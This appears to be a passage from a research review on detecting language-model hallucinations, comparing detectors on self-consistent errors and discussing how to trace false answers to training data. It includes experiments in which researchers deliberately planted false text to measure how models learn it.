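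For each model and dataset, Tan and colleagues built one test set whose wrong answers were all self-consistent and another whose wrong answers were all inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detector | SciQ, self-consistent | SciQ, inconsistent | TriviaQA, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
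| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Model's rating of its own answer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The researchers used a method called P(True) to get the model's rating of its own answer. They showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true".

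Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy performed best on inconsistent errors and worst on self-consistent ones. The pattern was similar for the other three models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Mistral. Across all four models and both datasets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

A score below 0.5 means that the detector did worse than guessing, which can easily happen here. If every self-consistent error has zero entropy, the detector can never rank one as more suspicious than a right answer. At best the two tie, which counts as half a success in the AUROC. If 92% of the right answers also have zero entropy and the other 8% have entropy above zero, the AUROC is 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.46. The actual entropies did not fit this assumption exactly, and two of the eight scores were slightly above 0.5.

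Semantic entropy's failure is not surprising, because Tan and colleagues selected the errors by almost the same property that it measures. The other detectors provide a fairer test, since the selection did not guarantee that they would do badly. All of them did worse on self-consistent errors. Average token probability scored between 0.46 and 0.63 on these errors across the four models, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 on inconsistent ones. An answer that a model gives every time tends to have a high probability, so this method mostly fails for the same reason as semantic entropy.

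Probes performed best on self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same dataset, it scored 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, it scored 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors. The hidden states therefore contain some information about these errors that the samples lack. This gives some support to the idea that a probe trained on correctness labels can detect propagation, but the test set may also contain inventions that the model happens to repeat, and the scores do not show which of the two the probes caught.

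### How the mix of errors sets a benchmark's score

An ordinary benchmark contains both self-consistent and inconsistent errors and gives each detector a single score. Because AUROC averages over all the wrong answers, that score is the average for the two groups of errors, weighted by their shares, as long as the right answers stay the same. With Tan and colleagues' results for semantic entropy on SciQ, a benchmark in which 30% of the errors are self-consistent would give

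0.3 × 0.461 + 0.7 × 0.882 ≈ 0.76

This looks like a respectable result for a detector that does worse than guessing on almost a third of the errors. The same calculation for other mixtures, with average token probability alongside, gives:

| Share of errors that are self-consistent | Semantic entropy | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
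| 50% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Which detector appears better can depend on the mixture of errors. Semantic entropy performs better when less than about 27% of errors are self-consistent, and average token probability performs better above that share. Two research teams could therefore recommend different detectors because their questions produced different mixtures of errors. The calculation cannot include the probes, because Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each group of errors.

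Self-consistent errors probably make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 72B. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors, of which 20 are self-consistent, and a larger one makes 50, of which 20 are self-consistent. With the scores above, semantic entropy's AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.71, even though the larger model is more accurate and the detector is no worse at detecting either kind of error.

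This trend fits Lin and colleagues' expectation that larger models would make more imitative errors, but there are other possible explanations. For example, a larger model may learn stronger default answers, such as that a French painter was probably born in Paris. The counts cannot distinguish these explanations because they do not show where the answers came from.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) also reports fully repeated errors. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, ten times each. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. The model answered only 27% of the questions correctly, which suggests that it did not see the passages and had to rely on its training.

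The 12% figure probably understates how many errors were self-consistent, because the same false answer can be worded differently. However, Li and colleagues used ten answers rather than 16, which makes complete agreement more likely. If the SciQ scores applied to this model, a 12% share of self-consistent errors would lower the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.88 to about 0.83.

### Asking a second model, or training for variety

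Tan and colleagues also tested whether a second model's hidden states could reveal errors that the first model's do not. They had noticed that different models seldom share their self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer to only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

Their method gives the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier. The verifier does not write an answer of its own. It only processes the text once, and a probe trained on its hidden states estimates whether the answer is wrong. The final score is

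(1 − *λ*) × (score from the first model's probe) + *λ* × (score from the verifier's probe)

where *λ* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the researchers chose on separate validation data. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding Qwen2.5 14B as the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 on SciQ and from 0.79 to 0.85 on TriviaQA. For Qwen2.5 14B on TriviaQA, with Llama 3.1 70B as the verifier, it rose from 0.85 to 0.93. The smallest gain was for Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, from 0.83 to 0.84.

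The verifier may help because it makes different mistakes or because it is more capable. Tan and colleagues tried four verifiers on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ, where the model's own probe scored 0.825. With Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model from another family, the verifier's probe scored 0.813 alone, but the combination reached 0.845. This is good evidence that a different model can improve detection even when it is no better on its own. With Qwen2.5 72B, however, the best weight was *λ* = 1, so the method used none of the first model's hidden states. It scored 0.869, but that improvement amounts to having a much larger model check the answer.

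The low overlap of 9.6% suggests that widely repeated falsehoods do not explain most self-consistent errors on these questions. If they did, one would expect two models trained on large amounts of web text to share more of the errors. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama 3.1 70B is five times the size of Qwen2.5 14B and may have learned the right answer to many questions that the smaller model got wrong. A false claim on one obscure website may also have reached only one of the models.

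Errors that both models share matter most for propagation. The verifier is least likely to catch a myth that is common enough to mislead both models. Adding a second model may therefore help mostly with errors that only one model makes, and less with popular misconceptions. Tan and colleagues' scores combine shared and unshared errors, so they don't show whether this is the case.

Li and colleagues tried to make models easier to check by fine-tuning them on several differently worded versions of each correct answer. They hoped that a model with more varied output would also contradict itself more often when it was wrong. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on SQuAD, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.705 to 0.749, compared with 0.720 after ordinary fine-tuning. A variant that trained the model to prefer varied sets of answers over repetitive ones reached 0.759.

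Li and colleagues also set the detector's threshold so that 80% of correct answers passed, then measured the share of hallucinations that passed too. Fine-tuning on varied answers reduced this share from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD, and from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real questions asked on Google. However, it also lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy on TriviaQA from 69% to 61%, although the preference training alone left accuracy unchanged.

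This training probably helps little with a well-learned falsehood, because rewording the claim that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis does not raise semantic entropy. The training is more likely to help with errors where the model already had an alternative answer available.

### Detectors on a test of common misconceptions

TruthfulQA was designed to contain popular falsehoods, unlike SciQ and TriviaQA, so it is a closer match for propagation. A wrong answer on it probably, though not certainly, comes from a false source. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used TruthfulQA's 817 questions to compare probes with detectors that rely on a model's output.

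Semantic entropy scored 0.55 to 0.60 on the four models in this comparison, including 0.58 on Qwen2 7B. Token entropy was closer to guessing, at 0.51 or 0.52. Probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 on the same four models and up to 0.97 across all 11 models that Cho and colleagues tested. To prevent a probe from memorising the questions, they never put answers to the same question in both its training and its test data. They also checked whether the probes relied on a difference in length between true and false answers, and a probe given only an answer's length scored 0.54.

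The gap largely disappeared on more ordinary questions. Qwen2 7B's rating of an answer scored 0.93 to 0.95 on SciQ and two other datasets. A simple classifier on its hidden states, which compares an answer with the average right answer and the average wrong one, scored 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, the rating scored 0.48 and the classifier 0.93. This is consistent with models endorsing misconceptions while their hidden states still differ between true and false answers.

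The experiment does not show that a probe would catch these misconceptions in a model's own answers. Cho and colleagues gave the models correct and incorrect answers from the dataset and recorded the hidden states as the models read them. Many of the incorrect answers may be ones the model would never have given. Results on SciQ suggest that supplied answers are much easier to judge. Qwen2 7B's ratings of the answers it was given scored at least 0.93, whereas Tan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B's ratings scored 0.76 on its own inconsistent errors and 0.62 on its self-consistent ones. The models and prompts differed between the studies, but the gap is large.

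The comparison may also be unfair to semantic entropy. Its low score could come partly from having to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer that someone else has written to the same question, which it is not designed to do.

Cho and colleagues did find that the information the probe uses in the hidden states has a modest influence on the model's answers. When they pushed the hidden states of Qwen2 7B Instruct towards the "correct" side while it answered TruthfulQA questions, its error rate fell, but only from 56% to 52%. Pushing them the other way raised it to 61%, while random changes had almost no effect.

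The probes' scores also depended heavily on their training questions. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the models with at least a billion parameters. A developer who wants to detect unknown falsehoods with a probe would therefore need varied training examples, and could not assume that a high score on known myths will carry over.

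### Confident answers about people who do not exist

The experiments so far show that detectors do badly on repeated errors and on common misconceptions. However, a confident error does not prove that the model learned from a false source. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested a case where that inference must fail, because they wrote the training data themselves and knew it contained no false source.

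The researchers generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on 10,000 of the profiles, each written in 50 different ways. With probability *ρ* (rho), a person's surname determined an attribute such as birth city. Otherwise the program picked the value at random. A surname is no help in predicting the attribute when *ρ* is zero, and is an excellent but imperfect guide when *ρ* is 0.9, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a birthplace in Russia.

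Wang and colleagues tested the detectors by asking the model for the birthplaces of people in its training data and of new people, whom they created by changing a middle name. For example, the training data includes a profile of Gracie Tessa Howell. It contains nothing about a Gracie Howell with a different middle name, so any birthplace the model gives for her is a fabrication. Every statement about the people in the training data was true within the fictional world, so the model had no false claims to repeat.

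Perplexity, two entropy measures, a method that uses the model's attention, and linear probes on its hidden states could tell known people from unknown ones when *ρ* was zero, but their performance fell sharply as *ρ* rose towards 0.9. The result was similar when the researchers continued training SmolLM2 1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text. A link between the wording of a question and the attribute it asked about had much the same effect. Perplexity separated known from unknown people almost perfectly without such a link, but did far worse as the link became stronger.

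In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, this kind of guess could be more consistent than an error repeated from a source. Suppose a model has learned the surname pattern exactly and gives the expected city a probability of 0.9, with the other 0.1 spread evenly over 100 cities. For simplicity, each city is treated as one token. At a temperature of 0.5, the expected city's probability rises to about 0.9999, and all 15 samples name it 99.8% of the time, so nearly every invented birthplace would count as a self-consistent error. The knuckle myth, with pages split 80 to 20, would count as one only about 40% of the time.

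Wang and colleagues trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unknown people, but this did not solve the problem. As *ρ* increased, the models declined less often to answer questions about other unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Models with a billion parameters were no more resistant than those with 100 million.

Wang and colleagues support these results with a proof for kernel regression, a simpler kind of model that predicts a new example's label from the labels of nearby examples. In the proof, the examples are points on a sphere with labels of +1 or −1. In one region, 99% of the points have the same label, and in another the labels are random. The average label is then 0.98 or −0.98 in the patterned region and zero in the random one. Under technical assumptions, a model that fits every training example and also generalises well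 will give outputs close to these averages for new points.

If the size of the output represents confidence, any threshold below 0.98 will pass new points in the patterned region, although the model has never seen them. A model that only memorised its examples would have no confidence about new points, which would make detection easy, but it could not generalise at all. The ability to generalise therefore makes the model's guesses about new points look like knowledge. The result also applies to certain very wide neural networks, though it is still a considerable simplification of a language model.

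Commercial models show a related pattern, but the evidence about sources is much weaker. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. They measured how often the people and things in a question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. Models were more consistent and confident when this overlap was high. For the two smaller models, most detectors did little better than guessing on the questions with the highest overlap.

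In one example, the model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model named the Association for Computing Machinery. "Computer scientist" overlaps much more with that association (0.079) than with the academy (0.010). Wang and colleagues reasonably suggest that the model relied on the general link between the profession and the society. However, Adve's own name also overlaps slightly with the association in Wikipedia, so the model could have learned of a real connection and confused the details. High overlap might also occur because some web page makes the false claim, a possibility that only the experiment with fictional people rules out.

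### Certain errors when the model can give the right answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that a model can be certain of a false answer even though it reliably gives the right one under another prompt. A confident error therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has learned the wrong answer.

The researchers first looked for questions that a model could answer, meaning that it gave the exact correct answer in its greedy response and in five samples at a temperature of 0.5. They then asked the same questions in two other settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a test that Bob only needs to pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Neither setting includes a false answer to the question.

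The researchers measured how certain the model was of the answers that were now wrong. They used the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in samples of equal size. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain by this threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

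Certainty in wrong answers was higher after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. In the child setting, about 20% of Mistral 7B's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B's certainty was about the same as the 9B version's or slightly higher, which gives little reason to think that larger models avoid the problem.

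For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of all the certain errors in either the child setting or the Alice and Bob setting occurred in both. Random selections of the same number of errors had an overlap of less than 4%. Some questions are therefore particularly likely to produce such errors, even with quite different prompts.

The results show that a model can be certain of an answer it would not ordinarily give, but they do not show that the false answers had no source. The training data may have contained both the right answer and a wrong one, and the new setting may have made the wrong one more likely. A prompt with spelling mistakes and a student content with a bare pass could plausibly steer a model towards text that contains errors. Simhi and colleagues also excluded cases in which the model could not give the right answer, so their 10–40% leaves out the myths that a model has learned most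 thoroughly.

Certainty therefore depends on the prompt as well as on the training data. The model answers correctly when asked the question plainly, but an evaluator who saw only its answer in the child setting might conclude that it had learned a falsehood and search the training data for it.

### Errors that rewording does not repair

Rewording a question is a stricter test of whether a model can produce the right answer. Kim and colleagues applied this test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using up to 30 rewordings of each question, several instructions and five sampling settings. They also tested whether the results changed when one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

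The table gives the share of each kind of error, together with the average share that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed:

| Kind of error | Share, no invitation | Missed | Share, with invitation | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer under at least one variation | 62% | 36% | 64% | 36% |
| Never right, never expressed doubt | 36% | 34% | 4% | 50% |
| Never right, sometimes expressed doubt | 2% | 23% | 32% | 31% |

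Without the invitation to admit ignorance, 36% of the errors looked like firm false beliefs, since the model was never right and never hesitated. That share fell to 4% with the invitation, so the model would admit ignorance on most of these questions if allowed to. A model that had learned a popular myth from thousands of pages would presumably be less ready to admit ignorance. The remaining 4% may therefore be more likely to show propagation than the original 36%, although it could also include strong guesses like those about the fictional people.

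On average, the seven detection methods missed half of these remaining errors, but their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. When there was no invitation, they missed the persistent errors slightly less often than the repairable ones. Whether rewording repairs an error is therefore a separate property from whether detectors miss it.

Some of the errors that rewording fixed could also be propagation. For these questions, the median share of rewordings that produced the right answer was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. A model trained on one true page for every five or six false ones might well show the same pattern, repeating the false claim most of the time. Kim and colleagues would still classify its error as one where the model has access to the right answer.

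Correction succeeded far more often on the repairable errors. When models were not invited to express doubt, uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of these errors but only 4% of the persistent ones, which no variation had repaired. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors. The classification therefore helps in choosing a remedy, but the remedy's success does not reveal the cause of an error either, because outside knowledge can correct a learned falsehood as well as fill a gap.

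### Why repetition does not identify the source

These experiments rule out self-consistency as a test for propagation. The experiments with fictional people show that a model can invent an answer with high confidence after training on text that contains no false statement. Conversely, the models that learned false reports about bushfire arrests repeated one false story with several different numbers. An evaluator who counted every self-consistent error as propagation would wrongly include the invented birthplaces and might miss the false arrest reports.

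In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a developer could check every sentence of the training data and find no false statements to remove, because the confident errors came from a pattern in true statements. Removing false pages would help only with errors that came from such pages, and the detectors' scores don't measure how many did.

Tan and colleagues leave open what causes self-consistent errors and call for controlled experiments on the question. Such experiments can show what kinds of training text lead a model to repeat a false answer. To trace the source of a particular answer in an existing model, an evaluator has to search its training text for the false claim.

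## Searching the training data for the false claim

In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks, such as writing code and summarising news articles, and used software to check about 150,000 responses. They then searched large collections of training text for some of the false claims, covering several kinds of error. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the results describe systems that are now several generations old.

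The researchers sort errors into three types. In a type A error, the training data contained the correct fact. In type B, it contained a false claim, or a claim that becomes false when the model takes it out of context. In type C, it contained neither the correct fact nor a false claim. An error can be both A and B. For example, a corpus might include news articles that correctly report that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that claim he was born in Kenya.

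| Correct fact in the data? | False claim in the data? | Type | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A | Fabrication |
| Yes | Yes | A and B | Possible propagation |
| No | Yes | B | Possible propagation |
| No | No | C | Fabrication |

The last column is the same whether or not the training data contains the correct fact. The difference does matter when choosing a remedy, because adding the fact to the training data may not help a model that has already seen it. Type B also covers more than propagation. For example, a character in a novel might say that the President was born in Kenya without anyone having claimed that it was true.

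### Packages, meetings and colleges

Python programmers import packages of ready-made code by name. Ravichander and colleagues asked models to solve programming problems from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and counted an imported package as invented if its name was missing from the Python Package Index, the main public catalogue. They then searched training text for the invented names. Of the eight models in this search, only OLMo had public training data, a corpus called Dolma. For the others, the researchers searched substitute corpora, using C4, a collection of web pages, for the Llama models and OpenWebText for the GPT models.

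| Model | Corpus | Invented names found |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma (its own) | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama 2 7B | C4 (stand-in) | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama 2 13B | C4 (stand-in) | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama 2 70B | C4 (stand-in) | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama 3 8B | C4 (stand-in) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 (stand-in) | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText (stand-in) | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText (stand-in) | 13 of 25 (52%) |

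These counts are small. If the names were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 28 to 50% for OLMo and 54 to 85% for Llama 3 70B. The share rises with model size in both Llama generations, which might mean that larger models repeat more of their training data.

The second search concerned meetings that could not have happened. A typical prompt asked about the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. GPT-4 never went along with such a prompt, while OLMo did so about two-thirds of the time. Ravichander and colleagues took 100 false accounts from each of three models and looked for documents that mentioned both people. Any document containing both names would have counted as a possible source, even a list of famous Europeans, but they found very few. This is fairly strong evidence that the models did not learn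 about the meetings from false text.

However, the prompt had called the meeting famous, so a model that merely agrees that the two men met is arguably repeating the user's error. The details it adds, such as where they met, are fabrications. Searching only the training data would not reveal this difference.

The third search covered US senators' education. The prompts asked whether any senator had represented a particular state and attended a particular college, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers examined 500 cases in which Llama and OLMo models gave a senator the wrong college. In this search, an error counted as type B only if the two names appeared in the same document and a sample of ten documents supported the false claim. For the Llama models, C4 commonly contained a Wikipedia article with the right college, which makes these type A errors.

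A model can also get an answer wrong when it has learned the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the only options were the two names. Many errors remained even when the model could answer separate questions about the relevant facts.

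Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations common in the training text. Given a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, a model may choose Albert Einstein over Enrico Fermi because Einstein's name so often appears with the theory. This can happen even if no page in the training data makes a false claim. Their mathematical account describes an extreme case, because it assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates, but the experiment fits well with what Ravichander and colleagues found for senators.

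### What a match can mean

Reading the matching documents weakens the case for treating the package search as the best evidence for propagation. Ravichander and colleagues read these documents for five invented packages from each model. Some names belonged to a file in the programmer's own project. Others were classes or functions inside another package, appeared in programs written in a different language, or referred to packages listed under a different name in the catalogue. Some packages were deprecated, which makes the model's suggestion closer to an outdated answer.

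All of these documents could be accurate. Llama 2 produced "rest_framework", which is the correct name to import after installing a package that the catalogue lists as "djangorestframework". OLMo's "your_project_directory" and Llama 3's "yourapp" are obviously placeholders for the reader to replace. GPT-4's "geometry_msgs" belongs to a widely used robotics system that has its own channels for distributing software. Like this one, some of the stronger models' supposed inventions really exist, which may explain why those models had more matches.

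A search for an ordinary sentence can also find pages that don't assert it. A page that debunks the knuckle myth may contain the words "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", and so may a quiz that asks whether this is true. Terms are also much easier to find than claims. When models simplified passages, about 65% of the 49 invented terms that the researchers could check occurred in the training data. When OLMo added outside facts to its summaries, the researchers looked at ten relevant documents for each fact they could check and found no support for any of the facts.

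True answers also have matches in the training data. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted sequences of one to five tokens in RedPajama, a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. On questions whose answers can be copied from a passage, a high count for the model's answer strongly indicated that it was true. But a common word such as "Paris" will have millions of matches even when it is the wrong answer.

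An evaluator could allow for accidental matches by searching for plausible wrong answers that the model did not give. Suppose a fraction *f* of these have a match, and the search succeeds for a fraction *s* of the claims that the model really did repeat. If a fraction *m* of the model's false answers have a match, the share that are propagated is

(*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

For Llama 3 70B's package names, *m* is 0.72. If the search finds every repeated claim (*s* = 1) and 40% of other plausible names also have a match (*f* = 0.4), the propagated share is 0.32/0.6, or 53%. If *f* is 0.6, the propagated share falls to 30%. These values of *f* are invented, but without such a comparison, readers cannot tell from the 72% figure how much the model was repeating.

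A stand-in corpus makes both *s* and *f* harder to estimate. C4 may lack the page a Llama model learned a claim from, or contain a page the model never saw. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a fact may be present only implicitly. A model might combine two documents that together imply a false claim, although neither states it.

### Tracing an answer through trillions of tokens

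*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the complete training data of open models instead of a stand-in for it. The tool covers three OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the text for post-training.

Reading through the training data for every answer would take far too long, so the researchers sort it in advance. The result is, in effect, an alphabetical list of copies of the corpus, one starting from each token. To find the longest match starting at a given word in an answer, the tool looks up where the text from that word onwards would fall in the list. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with that text. The tool searches from every position in the answer at once and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of around 450 tokens.

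Most of the matches are short and uninteresting, so the tool filters them. It multiplies the frequencies in the training data of each match's tokens and keeps the matches with the lowest products, up to one for every 20 tokens in the answer. This favours long matches with rare words. The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining match and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the answer.

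The design suits users who want to know where some wording came from, but it may hide the source of a false answer. The false part is often a short, common string, such as the "15 June" that DeepSeek-V3 gave for a birthday, and the filter could easily discard it. The top documents also aren't always closely related to the answer. Across 98 conversations, GPT-4o gave the first document an average relevance of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat a retrieved document as the cause of the answer or as evidence for it.

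Exact matching also fails when a model rewords its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it trailed that method by 30 to 45 percentage points on a measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source. Each new name breaks a long match into short fragments that many unrelated documents share. A false claim that a model has reworded should be hard to trace for the same reason.

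The bushfire experiment by Tian and Rizoiu is a test case because the researchers knew the source and the models sometimes changed the number of arrests. An evaluator who searched for a changed figure, such as 133 arrests, would not find it in the posts and might classify the whole answer as a fabrication. It would be better to search separately for the number and the story of mass arrests. The evaluator could then classify the number as fabrication and the story as propagation.

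Influence functions address cause more directly by estimating how much each training example contributed to an answer. They use the model's gradients, which describe how its outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. A document could therefore score highly even if it shared no wording with the answer. According to Liu, Blanton and colleagues, the method works on a small scale but requires too much computation for trillions of tokens.

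### Planting a falsehood to establish cause

Even a complete search can only show that a model could have learned a claim from its training data. To show that the data caused the answer, researchers need to know whether the model would have given the same answer after training on different text. They can test this by training the model more than once and varying the text.

Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading bushfire posts, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral text. The passages were in the same positions and made up the same 1.76% of the training text. Copies trained on the misleading posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts never mentioned arson, yet 13 of the 15 assertions were in answers to those ten. The size of the effect is uncertain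 because the three training runs on misleading posts produced five, two and eight such answers out of 12 each.

The researchers also varied the number and the wording separately. Models still generated claims of arson arrests when the posts gave the correct figure of 24 but kept the misleading wording about arrests. Correcting only the number in the training text would therefore have left the cause of the false story in place.

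Control groups help separate the effect of false text from the effect of additional training. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false statements about capital cities, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.39 percentage points. The score of a copy trained on true statements fell by nearly as much. The 0.31-point difference between the two was well within the margin of error, so most of the drop came from the additional training, regardless of whether the statements were true.

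Churina and colleagues found that the same amount of planted false text changed models' preferences more on concrete, familiar facts than on specialised or date-specific ones. Models often kept preferring the right answer for a long time, then switched abruptly. With only false text, a visible shift began after about 100,000 tokens. The number of false pages a search finds is therefore a poor guide to whether those pages changed a model's answer.

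These experiments add the falsehoods after pretraining, in a much more concentrated form than training data would usually contain. Some developers have begun to plant material during pretraining. *Gaperon* (2025), the technical report on a family of open English-French models, describes adding 130 entries about invented facts and entities, which the developers have reserved for later studies of misinformation. *Apertus* (2025) describes including documents about fictional events in the pretraining text of another open model, partly to test what the model learns beyond their exact wording. Because the events are fictional, an evaluator can be confident that the model learned about them only from these documents.

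### Labels that do not require a search

Most developers keep their training data private, so a benchmark that could separate wrong knowledge from missing knowledge without searching that data would be useful. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides 9,448 questions into four groups, two of which resemble these categories. "Knowledge error" means the model has stored incorrect or outdated information, and "knowledge missing" means it lacks the information it needs. The other two groups cover reasoning and following instructions.

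All 24 models in the study had a higher error rate on the knowledge-error questions than on the missing-knowledge questions. The rates were 13.8% and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 17.8% and 5.6% for GPT-5.2. These results do not establish that models repeat false information more often than they invent it, because the questions were grouped without checking what the tested models had learned. A language model assigned each question to a group after reading the question and its reference answer, and human experts reviewed the selection. A wrong answer to a knowledge-error question therefore counts as a knowledge error whatever its cause.

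The groups' contents don't fit their labels very well either. TruthfulQA supplies 471 of the 1,933 knowledge-error questions, which may well bring out misconceptions that a model has learned. But another 735 test whether a model confuses similar people, things or words, which can happen even if all its training data is correct. Wu and colleagues also included rare encyclopedia entries in this group that they expected the models not to have memorized, although that sounds more like missing knowledge. The definition also covers both incorrect and outdated information, so it can't be used to separate propagation from stale answers.

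Some questions in the missing-knowledge group are more informative. They ask about invented universities, festivals and countries, so a false answer is very likely a fabrication, provided the prompt contains no false claim about the invented subject. But the group also contains recent news and questions from ordinary science datasets, where a model could have learned something false. Some of PRISM's questions could therefore help an evaluator measure fabrication, but PRISM cannot replace HALoGEN's searches.

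### Models that learn from their own inventions

Anyone who searches published training data for a false claim assumes that the claim was there before the model produced it. But during post-training, models also learn from text they write themselves. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studies what happens to the false statements in this text.

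The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times and writes out its reasoning before the answer. An attempt with a correct final answer earns a reward, and training makes the whole attempt more probable, including the reasoning. In their example, a model reasons that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts this, and correctly answers "Mount Everest". The reward reinforces the false statement about Arizona along with the correct answer.

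How much a false statement in a correct attempt is reinforced depends on the other attempts at the same question. The usual formula takes the reward for an attempt, subtracts the average for that question and divides by the standard deviation. If one of eight attempts is correct, it receives (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.65. If seven are correct, each of those receives (1 − 0.875)/0.33, or about 0.38. A false statement is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly when it appears in the only correct attempt as when it appears in one of seven. This may explain why Atmakuru and Goyal found that models memorised falsehoods most strongly from the hardest questions.

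Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on 3,609 questions each from TriviaQA and QuALITY, a dataset of questions about articles and short books. GPT-4.1 mini picked out false statements from the reasoning in successful attempts and turned each into a multiple-choice question whose options were the false statement and three plausible alternatives. The researchers compared how often a model chose the false statement before and after training on it. As a control, they collected false statements the models made about questions that were not used in training.

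| Dataset | Trained falsehoods | Held-out falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | +5.66 points | +0.47 points |
| TriviaQA | +4.01 points | −0.13 points |
| Average | +4.83 points | +0.17 points |

If training had only made the models more confident in general, the held-out falsehoods should have gained too. Retracting a falsehood made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, the increase for retracted statements was within 0.18 points of the increase for the others in every model. A second round of training did not make the models forget the falsehoods, and a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model reduced the effect on QuALITY by only about half a point.

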